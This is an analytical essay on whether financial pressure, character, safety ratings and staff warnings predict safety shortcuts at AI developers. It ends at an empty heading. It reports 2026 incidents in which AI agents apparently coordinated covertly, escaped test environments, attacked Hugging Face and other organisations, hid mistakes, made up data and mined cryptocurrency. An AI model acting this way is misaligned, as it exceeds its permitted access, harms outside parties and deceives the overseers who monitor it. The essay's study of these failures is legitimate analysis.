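Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

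### When business is too good

Rich companies are not necessarily careful. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, whose fortunes depend on world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because each hour spent on safety cost more in lost production. But extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of production.

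The two findings fit together. A company may cut corners because it can't afford safety or because delay has become expensive. An AI developer with plenty of money could still face the second kind of pressure if customers would leave for a rival's newer model. Its cash balance would then be misleading, and a forecaster would do better to estimate how much a month's delay would cost the company.

Deadlines set by investors can also make delay expensive. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared American companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that barely reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. About one in 24 workers at these companies was injured, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to the trade publication OHS Insider. After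 allowing for other differences between the companies, the injury rate was 5 to 15 per cent higher at those that barely reached their forecasts.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises the researchers' explanation. Injuries at these companies were higher where managers had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees produced more, presumably by working faster or longer. The researchers think managers often overlook safety when a target is close, rather than consciously sacrificing it. If they are right, inattention caused many of the extra injuries, and inattention doesn't count as a dangerous shortcut unless someone had been warned.

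The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a company would lose by taking a shortcut as well as what it would gain.

Outside attention can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially when their own governance was weak. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, since analysts may both monitor managers and set them hard targets.

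A forecaster can't know which companies will barely meet their targets until the period is over, and by then the injuries have happened. Debt is a more useful predictor because it is visible a year ahead.

### Comparing pressure with a record

The effects of financial pressure in these studies are about 5 to 15 per cent. If the average company had a 20 per cent chance of taking some shortcut this year, a 12 per cent increase would bring it to 22.4 per cent, which is hardly enough to change anyone's mind about a particular company. The effects of past conduct are far larger. Financial advisers with an offence on record were five times as likely as average to offend, and the 1 per cent of Chicago police officers with the highest risk scores were 6.7 times as likely.

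This comparison somewhat understates how well pressure predicts shortcuts. Most injuries happen without anyone deciding to skip a safeguard, so injury counts obscure any effect pressure has on deliberate shortcuts. Debt and profit forecasts are also crude measures of the pressure managers feel. The police and adviser studies counted misconduct, which is closer to a deliberate shortcut than an injury is.

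The studies also can't show whether character or pressure matters more, because each compared cases that were similar in one of the two. The adviser study compared close colleagues, who were under roughly the same pressure, so it shows who is more likely to offend in a given situation. Cohn and Wardlaw compared the same workplace in different years, when much about the company and its managers stayed the same, so their study shows when injuries are more likely.

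### Persons and situations

Psychologists have argued about this since 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed attempts to predict behaviour from personality measures and concluded that these measures were poor guides to what a person would do in a particular situation. For example, someone who cheats in an exam may be honest about money. Mischel's critics called his position situationism, the view that circumstances explain conduct better than character does.

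In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent theology students from one building to another to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped by the side of the road. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger, but this made no significant difference to whether they stopped. According to Stanford SPARQ, a behavioural science centre, 63 per cent of the unhurried students stopped, and hurried students were less likely to. How religious the students were did not predict whether they helped, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos.

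Unlike the race experiment, this one varied the pressure itself, so it is better evidence that pressure changes conduct. But Darley and Batson report that only 40 students took part, and a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect of personality. A hurried student may also not have noticed that the man needed help, while an executive who skips a test after a written warning knows about the problem.

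Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in a series of papers beginning in 1979. He argued that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts, which depend heavily on luck and circumstance. A person's conduct is much more consistent when averaged over many occasions. For instance, whether an employee is late on Tuesday is a poor guide to whether he will be late on Friday, but his record for one year is a good guide to his record for the next.

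A standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows why. Let *r* be the correlation between any two single acts by the same people, and *k* the number of acts in each average. The correlation between two such averages is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between single acts, *r*, is 0.2, one act is a weak guide to another. The correlation between averages of ten acts, *R*, is then 0.71, which is strong. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right.

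Epstein's argument helps explain why the number of past complaints in Chicago predicted misconduct better than their seriousness did. It may also explain why the gambles in the race experiment predicted nothing, since each participant chose only one gamble.

But averaging can't make the next act predictable. Under the same assumptions, a person's average over ten past acts correlates at 0.38 with one new act, and no number of past acts can raise that correlation above 0.45, the square root of *r*. If a forecaster knows of only three relevant decisions by an executive, the correlation is 0.29. These figures also assume that all the acts are about equally similar to one another, and an AI executive's safety decisions are not.

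A forecaster who uses character should therefore predict a pattern, such as how many promised tests a company will skip over three years. Predicting whether it will skip a particular test in March is much harder, and knowing the chief executive well would help only a little.

People and their situations are also less separate than the dispute implies. Executives help create the pressure they face when they decide how much to borrow, which release dates to promise and whether to tell staff that a rival is about to win. In the race experiment, an opponent's Unsafe move was often partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. If a company is always short of time, a forecaster should ask who keeps agreeing to the deadlines.

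### Two companies under the same pressure

Pressure is most useful for forecasting changes over time. Suppose two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of taking a shortcut in a quiet year, and a close race doubles that to 20 per cent. If their decisions are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it rises from 19 to 36 per cent. A regulator with only a few inspectors might reasonably send them when two companies are about to release competing models, or when a developer has promised investors a date it is struggling to meet.

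The race would not help the regulator choose between the two companies. If only one of them took the shortcut, either would be equally likely to be the one. An indicator can't rank companies if it has the same value for all of them, however strong its effect.

To choose, the regulator would need to know how the companies differ, such as in their past conduct, what their staff think of management's commitment to safety, or what they would lose by taking a shortcut. Suppose the regulator used such evidence to estimate that one company had a 30 per cent chance of taking the shortcut and the other a 15 per cent chance. If exactly one took it, it would be the first company 71 per cent of the time. Character may even matter more when everyone is under pressure, because the company most willing to take the risk can act without the others' agreement (the unilateralist's curse).

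Nobody has measured how much a close race changes the conduct of AI developers, so the doubling in this example is a guess. Researchers could start by recording how long each developer tests a new model before release, and whether that period gets shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch. They would need to account for other causes of faster testing, such as better tools. If testing periods shortened at every developer after a rival's launch, that would be evidence that competitive pressure leads to shorter testing. If they shortened repeatedly at only one developer, its rivals' launches would explain the timing but not why only that developer responded.

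## Did safety ratings and staff warnings point to the AI companies that had incidents in 2026?

The companies with the best marks in two safety ratings were the ones whose AI systems later broke into other people's computers. Staff warnings were a better guide to which companies would have incidents. Months before the worst incident, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly. But outsiders learned of this only afterwards, and nobody has counted how often employees send such warnings at companies where nothing goes wrong.

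### How the ratings work

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about AI safety, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

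OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst at showing how they protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average for that promise was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero could mean that a company had broken its promise, or that it had kept the promise but published nothing about it. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't produce any. OpenAI lost a point for not showing that it gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, but 14 of the 16 companies lost the same point, so it did little to set OpenAI apart. None of the 30 indicators covered whether a company could keep a model inside a test environment.

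The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, relies on expert judgement instead. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. They used news reports and company documents, and surveyed nine companies, five of which responded. Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

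Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Those worries might lower every company's grade without changing the ranking. Mistral objected to the ranking, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers choose the safety controls themselves.

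The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its grades on 3 June, before the summer's incidents became public, so the grades are a fair test of whether a rating could have warned of them. The institute never presented the grades as forecasts. It admits that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, and that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document.

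### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

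OpenAI's systems also tried to breach other organisations, including the websites of US government agencies. They hid mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. About a dozen incidents had occurred by late September, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). California's attorney general later spoke of 80, perhaps because OpenAI had reported more by then or because he counted smaller ones.

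Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other computers, the same article reports. Three Anthropic models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, and one of them released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

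Alibaba, a Chinese company with a low grade, had a similar problem. During a training run, its agent ROME began probing internal networks without instruction. It opened a connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected the activity before the research team did, the Future of Life Institute reports.

| Company | Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI systems that got out of control |
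|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | Breached three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | Attacked Hugging Face, probed US government websites, and others |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | Escaped a test environment and attacked other computers |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | Escaped a test environment and attacked other computers |
| Z.ai | not scored | D− (0.88) | – |
| Alibaba | not scored | D− (0.87) | Connected to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency |
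| xAI | not scored | F (0.65) | – |
| DeepSeek | not scored | F (0.47) | – |
| Mistral | not scored | F (0.33) | – |

A dash means only that neither The New York Times nor the index describes such an incident at that company.

The four companies whose models attacked outsiders have the four highest grades. If a low grade is treated as a warning, the index has an AUC of 0, the worst possible score, because these companies have the higher grade in all 20 pairs they form with the other five. If the grades were unrelated to the attacks, this would happen once in 126 times. Counting Alibaba as a fifth case makes only one pair in 20 correct. The White House scores did about as badly, with all four companies among the top six of sixteen.

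### Capability, testing and disclosure

A model can't break out of a network through a software flaw unless it can find one, and the companies with the best grades build the most capable models. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Many of the companies with poor White House scores, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell software to businesses and don't compete to build the most powerful models, so they could hardly have had an incident of this kind.

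Capability can't explain every incident, or the difference between OpenAI's record and Anthropic's. ROME, a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, still reached an outside computer. The institute considered Anthropic's Mythos the strongest model available in early summer, but OpenAI had the most known incidents, and experts told The New York Times that OpenAI's were the most troubling.

Testing is another likely cause, because a company that never tests its models' hacking skills can't lose control of a model during such a test. Companies get credit in the index for running these tests, even though many of the escapes happened during them. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four companies failed.

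A forecaster would need to know how many tests each company runs to compare them fairly. Suppose company A runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year and loses control of a model in 0.3 per cent of them, while company B runs 50 and loses control in 2 per cent. A will have about three incidents a year and B about one, although each of B's tests is nearly seven times as likely to go wrong. No outsider seems to have these figures for the real companies.

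Disclosure must also explain some of the pattern. All four companies whose models attacked outsiders answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Wang and colleagues measured little except disclosure. Companies may also not know about their own incidents. OpenAI found several cases of unauthorised internet access only when it went back and looked for them.

But OpenAI's openness can't be why we know about the biggest incident. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If secretive companies' agents were attacking others on that scale, some victims would probably have noticed, though they might not have known whose agents they were.

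Capability and testing probably explain most of the pattern, and disclosure makes it look stronger than it is. Nobody can say how much each contributes, because there are only nine companies and the same few rank highest on all three.

A forecaster who counted broken pledges would again think the companies with the best grades were the worst, because the ratings reward pledges and only a company that has made one can break it. The institute's reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development or deployment on hold. In the second, it said its response "may" involve doing so, and the current version contains no such commitment. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no framework of their own.

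### Harmful products

Ratings might better predict harm from products that companies release on purpose. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X over 24 hours. According to the institute's summary of press reports, researchers found that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

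xAI first blamed users and warned that anyone making illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Guardian then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

xAI's failing grade in July looks like a success for the index, but the reviewers had the scandal in front of them when they gave it. The edition of December 2025 is a better test, since it came out before the scandal. It gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight companies. Three companies had done better and four worse, so as a warning about xAI the December ranking has an AUC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The July ranking would score 0.75, which shows how easily a rating can seem to predict something it has already taken into account.

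Companies with better grades also face serious claims about their products. OpenAI and Google are defending lawsuits over the deaths of users. Google says its chatbot referred one of these users to a crisis hotline many times, and OpenAI says it has since replaced the version of ChatGPT that another user had used. A jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. xAI looks much worse when judged by its products, but the companies with the highest grades don't look safe either.

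### What OpenAI's staff warned about

The two OpenAI employees told executives, in messages that The New York Times saw, that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company then added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

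Workers had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company takes any safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development.

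Reporters saw the messages, so the evidence that staff gave a warning doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the word of anonymous employees. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article states.

OpenAI had itself described a similar danger in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which went out in April. The company wrote that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside the company before any release, and that such a model "could plausibly succeed" if it tried to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI said it was monitoring its internal coding agents for this reason. That may be true even if the employees were right, because the monitoring may not have covered the hacking tests.

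The reviewers' advice to OpenAI in the index was a better warning than the company's grade. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after staff across the company were already using it. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it began. But OpenAI drew this criticism partly because it answered the question, so even the written advice favours companies that disclose less.

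OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. A forecaster who relied on the accusations about Altman's character might have correctly expected trouble at OpenAI but blamed the wrong person. However, the article does not name the executives who answered the two employees, and Altman may still have set the release dates that others were trying to meet. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memos also said that Brockman shouldn't be running OpenAI either.

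Outside researchers had trouble getting OpenAI's attention too. In July the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri says the company acted immediately on the flaws that outsiders reported.

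### Could outsiders have used the warnings?

The public learned about the employees' emails on 29 September, more than two months after the attack, so outside forecasters could not have used them to predict trouble. A board member could have, if anyone had shown the emails to the board.

The index describes an earlier case and OpenAI's response to it, so both were public before the attack on Hugging Face. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI only banned the account, eight months before the killings, and the attacker opened another. The company said at first that the conversations had not shown a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised, and OpenAI made its rules for contacting the police more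 flexible.

Someone who knew about Tumbler Ridge had some reason to expect OpenAI to overrule its staff again. That case would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff may flag many users who never hurt anyone. The emails about monitoring have the same weakness as NASA's files on Challenger. Both became public only after something had gone wrong, and any rejected warnings that were not followed by an incident are missing.

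Warnings that other companies rejected are also missing from the evidence. The institute found no public reports of whistleblowers at Anthropic or retaliation against them since the summer of 2025, but Anthropic's models still escaped. As with hotlines in other industries, a lack of public complaints is not very reassuring.

The institute also rated the companies' whistleblowing policies. OpenAI's scored 5.4 out of 10, close to the highest score, Anthropic's 5.7. OpenAI's policy got full marks for protecting employees who report breaches of the company's safety commitments. The policy may have worked as written, since employees did raise concerns, but a written policy is poor evidence of whether executives will act on them.

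### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he published an essay in the Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objects in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear.

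The former OpenAI safety employee wants AI companies to copy the nuclear and aviation industries, which design their systems so that no single failure causes a disaster. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he cites the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

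Robinson has firsthand knowledge of OpenAI's safety work, and his account fits what the two employees described. But he published it after the incidents, so it doesn't count as a prediction. Neither outlet reports that he named a safeguard that executives had told staff to skip. He also criticizes other AI companies, so his essay is more useful for judging the industry than for comparing OpenAI with its rivals.

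Earlier departures count as predictions of a kind. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its approach to safety, and that June current and former employees called for a "right to warn" the public. Ranking companies by the number of safety staff who quit in protest would probably have put OpenAI first, and OpenAI went on to have the most known incidents. That ranking would have done better than either rating. But this is evidence from one company, and OpenAI's former employees attract far more press attention than Alibaba's. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that the problem is in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he thinks other AI companies are not much better.

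### Which incidents followed a known and skipped safeguard?

An escaped model is not proof of a dangerous shortcut, so it matters what each company knew or had been told beforehand.

| Case | What the company knew or had been told | Its reply | Did it follow a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Two employees had warned about poor monitoring | It takes concerns seriously, and the agents used an unknown flaw | Probably, if the employees' account is right |
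| OpenAI: internet access in September | It had added new safeguards, which failed | It paused training and began a review | No sign of one |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge | Twelve employees had reportedly advised calling the police | The messages did not meet its threshold | Disputed |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Its instructions required internet access to be off | A testing partner left it on | Not by Anthropic's account |
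| Alibaba: ROME | No reported warning | It described the incident in a research paper | No sign of one |
| xAI: sexualised images | It had acknowledged the problem on X, but the app still made the images | It blamed users, then announced restrictions | Possibly, after 15 January |
| Meta: chatbots for minors | Staff had repeatedly warned against romantic and sexual chats, according to court filings | The state chose its documents selectively | Alleged |

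The New York Times gives too little detail about the escapes at Google and Meta to classify them.

Even in the Hugging Face case, skipping the safeguard may not have caused the attack, because the employees had asked for better monitoring, which doesn't fix a software flaw. But the attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were responsible. Better monitoring would probably have stopped the agents sooner.

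The index looks better when the outcome is a possible shortcut instead of an escape. Among the five big American developers, where leaks and lawsuits are most likely to expose a shortcut, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each have at least one possible case in the table, while Anthropic and Google have none. In December 2025 the index had ranked the five, from highest to lowest, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Of the six pairs of one company with a possible case and one without, it ordered five correctly, for an AUC of 0.83, and was wrong only in rating OpenAI above Google.

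This result is fragile. Picking three of the five companies at random would do at least as well one time in five, and one leaked email at Google or Anthropic could change the score. Meta also almost certainly made its decisions about chatbots before the December grades came out, so the reviewers weren't forecasting them.

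## How accurate have forecasts of AI companies' safety conduct been?

People on several websites have estimated how likely AI companies were to take particular actions on safety. These forecasts are easier to score than the ratings, but few of the questions have closed. Forecasters were right that no leading developer would announce a halt to its large training runs before 2026. They did worse in June 2026, when they gave about a 10 per cent chance that any of four companies would pause work for safety reasons by the end of the year. OpenAI announced a pause ten weeks later. Nobody seems to have asked in advance whether Anthropic would drop its pledge to pause, though some people now say they expected it.

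### The pauses that did not come

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates into a community forecast. One user-written question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people submitted forecasts, and Metaculus settled the question as No for all three companies.

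A later Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs*, covered the same companies up to the end of 2025. It would resolve Yes if one of them announced a halt to every run over some size limit and cited safety as the reason. According to the rules of a copy on the play-money betting site Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a pause of any length would count. The Metaculus forecast was 5 per cent in October 2024 and 4 per cent that December, and had fallen to 0.1 per cent by October 2025.

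None of the three companies appears to have made such an announcement in time, so the December forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016, where 0 is perfect. This is weak evidence of skill, because companies rarely stop training their best models and anyone who assumed that 2025 would resemble 2024 would have scored about as well. To show skill, the forecasters would have had to raise their estimate before a year in which a company did pause.

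### Bets on Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

Manifold's traders bet on when Anthropic would reach these levels. In January 2025, traders in *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* gave a 6 per cent chance of an announcement by the end of the year, and Anthropic did not make one. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* stood at 72 per cent in April 2025. The rules required Anthropic to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging".

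A month later Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, as Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, so a strict judge could have answered No. A similar question on Manifold, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved Yes on 23 May.

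Another market was about whether the policy would ever make Anthropic stop. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, thought there was a substantial chance that it would, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, turned an argument about this into a bet. Traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause scaling* bet on whether those commitments would delay Anthropic's work on more powerful models by at least a month. In February 2025, the market had 29 traders and a price of 21 per cent. The price fell to 11 per cent by that October and was close to zero by April 2026.

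Habryka and Hubinger were to settle the question together. If they disagreed, they would turn to five other people in order. The third was Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who had joined Anthropic and would soon lead the rewrite of the policy.

One trader pointed out that the market would resolve Yes even if Anthropic paused for only a month or two, made a token improvement and carried on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5 per cent. Another asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. Habryka, who was betting on No, replied that he would answer No unless the new commitments were at least roughly as strong as the old ones.

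The market could therefore resolve No if Anthropic's models never became dangerous enough to trigger the commitments, if the company got its safeguards ready in time, or if it weakened the policy. Anthropic says it had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them. Traders who expected Anthropic to weaken the policy and traders who expected it to finish the safeguards on time would both have bet on No, so the low price is not evidence that traders foresaw a broken promise.

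### Anthropic drops the pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, without the pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI review by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would adopt those only if other developers did too, or if it had a clear lead. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals that it did not regard as hard commitments, and Risk Reports every three to six months giving its reasons for going ahead with its models.

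Anthropic gave two main reasons: less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped while its rivals carried on, and the pledge had given it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The second reason is a problem for forecasting whether companies will keep their promises, because a company can technically keep such a promise by never declaring that the condition applies.

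Critics called the change a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the pledge, and that Anthropic had benefited when senior employees talked about it as if it were binding. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thinks a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. But he accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to stop, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

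The earlier versions support part of this defence. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 does not require a rival to do that first. Anthropic had a right to revise its policy, but in 2026 it gave itself more freedom than either earlier clause allowed.

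Dropping the pledge made a future shortcut easier, but it was not itself a dangerous shortcut, since Anthropic removed no safeguard that it was using. Williams and Freund think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

### Who saw it coming?

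After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A LessWrong user searched but could not find anywhere he had written this beforehand. Another user remembered Yudkowsky making similar predictions to Anthropic employees at a 2024 gathering, with about 30 people in the room. Those people have good reason to credit him, but everyone else would need to know exactly what he predicted, how confident he was, and which of his other predictions failed.

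Mikhail Samin put his distrust in writing in November 2025, three months before the change, in an essay called *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. The title gives no date or probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it, but it does show that he formed his opinion beforehand. Mowshowitz had bet on No in Habryka's market, which is weaker evidence because No could come about in several ways.

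The best public warning was probably in the policy itself. By October 2024, anyone who compared the first two versions could see that the escape clause had become much wider. In May 2025, a journalist reported that Anthropic might have abandoned another of its original promises, about ASL-4, when it released Claude 4 Opus.

The policy also seemed to require more than Anthropic could do. Karnofsky writes that most people took the higher levels to mean that the company would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought they might reach those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely. He had been pushing for the new policy for about a year before it came out, so he started around the time Habryka's market stood at 21 per cent. An outsider could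 have worked out that Anthropic would have to choose between the pledge and its plans, but only insiders knew that one of the people in charge of the policy already wanted to change it.

In April 2026, Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep going almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic later disclosed a month-long training pause in its stock-market filing, according to the Hindustan Times article about the company's security failures. The pause meets his conditions only if a month counts as "extended" and the cost was significant.

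### Writing a question about a broken promise

*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a post on LessWrong, found many of AI companies' safety commitments too vague for a forecasting question about whether the companies would renege on them. Google DeepMind's framework described safeguards that "may" apply to its models. OpenAI said that if a model reached the critical level it would "focus our efforts" on solving the safety problems. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal its model weights, without saying whether that meant a 40 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance.

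The author then tried to define reneging. A statement would count as a commitment only if it used words like "will", "shall" or "commit to" and set a condition for continuing development or release, or for key security. A company would renege if it formally retracted or weakened such a commitment, or if credible evidence showed that it had failed to carry it out. Forecasters were to read these standards as leniently as possible. Anthropic would break its promise about theft only if its leaders thought a theft was "not unlikely" and then made no attempt to improve security.

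This definition supports two contradictory judgments of Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic weakened a commitment from the previous version, which counts as reneging. But the previous version allowed revisions, so a lenient judge could say that Anthropic kept to its terms.

The question also applies only if one of the companies has built a model that would meet OpenAI's critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under one of the post's three criteria, a model qualifies if an expert using it develops a previously unknown threat as harmful as the most dangerous biological agents, while a similar expert without it fails. No responsible person would run that experiment, so forecasters might never find out whether the question applied.

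It would help to ask separately about the different things people mean by a broken promise.

| Question | How to settle it | Answer for Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company remove or weaken a named sentence? | Compare the two documents | Yes |
| Did it invoke an exception in the existing policy? | Look for a statement by the company | No, it replaced the policy |
| Did it go ahead without a safeguard while the policy still required it? | Find a leak, an admission or a court ruling | No sign of it |

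A forecasting question about a company's safety policy has to quote the sentence it asks about, because companies revise these policies so often that a question about any change at all would be too easy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute counts four pledges to pause that companies have weakened. If someone had asked forecasters about each of them in 2024, there would now be four answers to score.

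Even careful rules for resolving a forecasting question leave some cases open. In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander discusses a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power in Iran. The rules counted him as out of power if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and Alexander asks whether being stuck in a lift for half an hour would qualify. A question about a company's promises should therefore name a judge who has no stake in the company or the bet.

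### OpenAI's pauses

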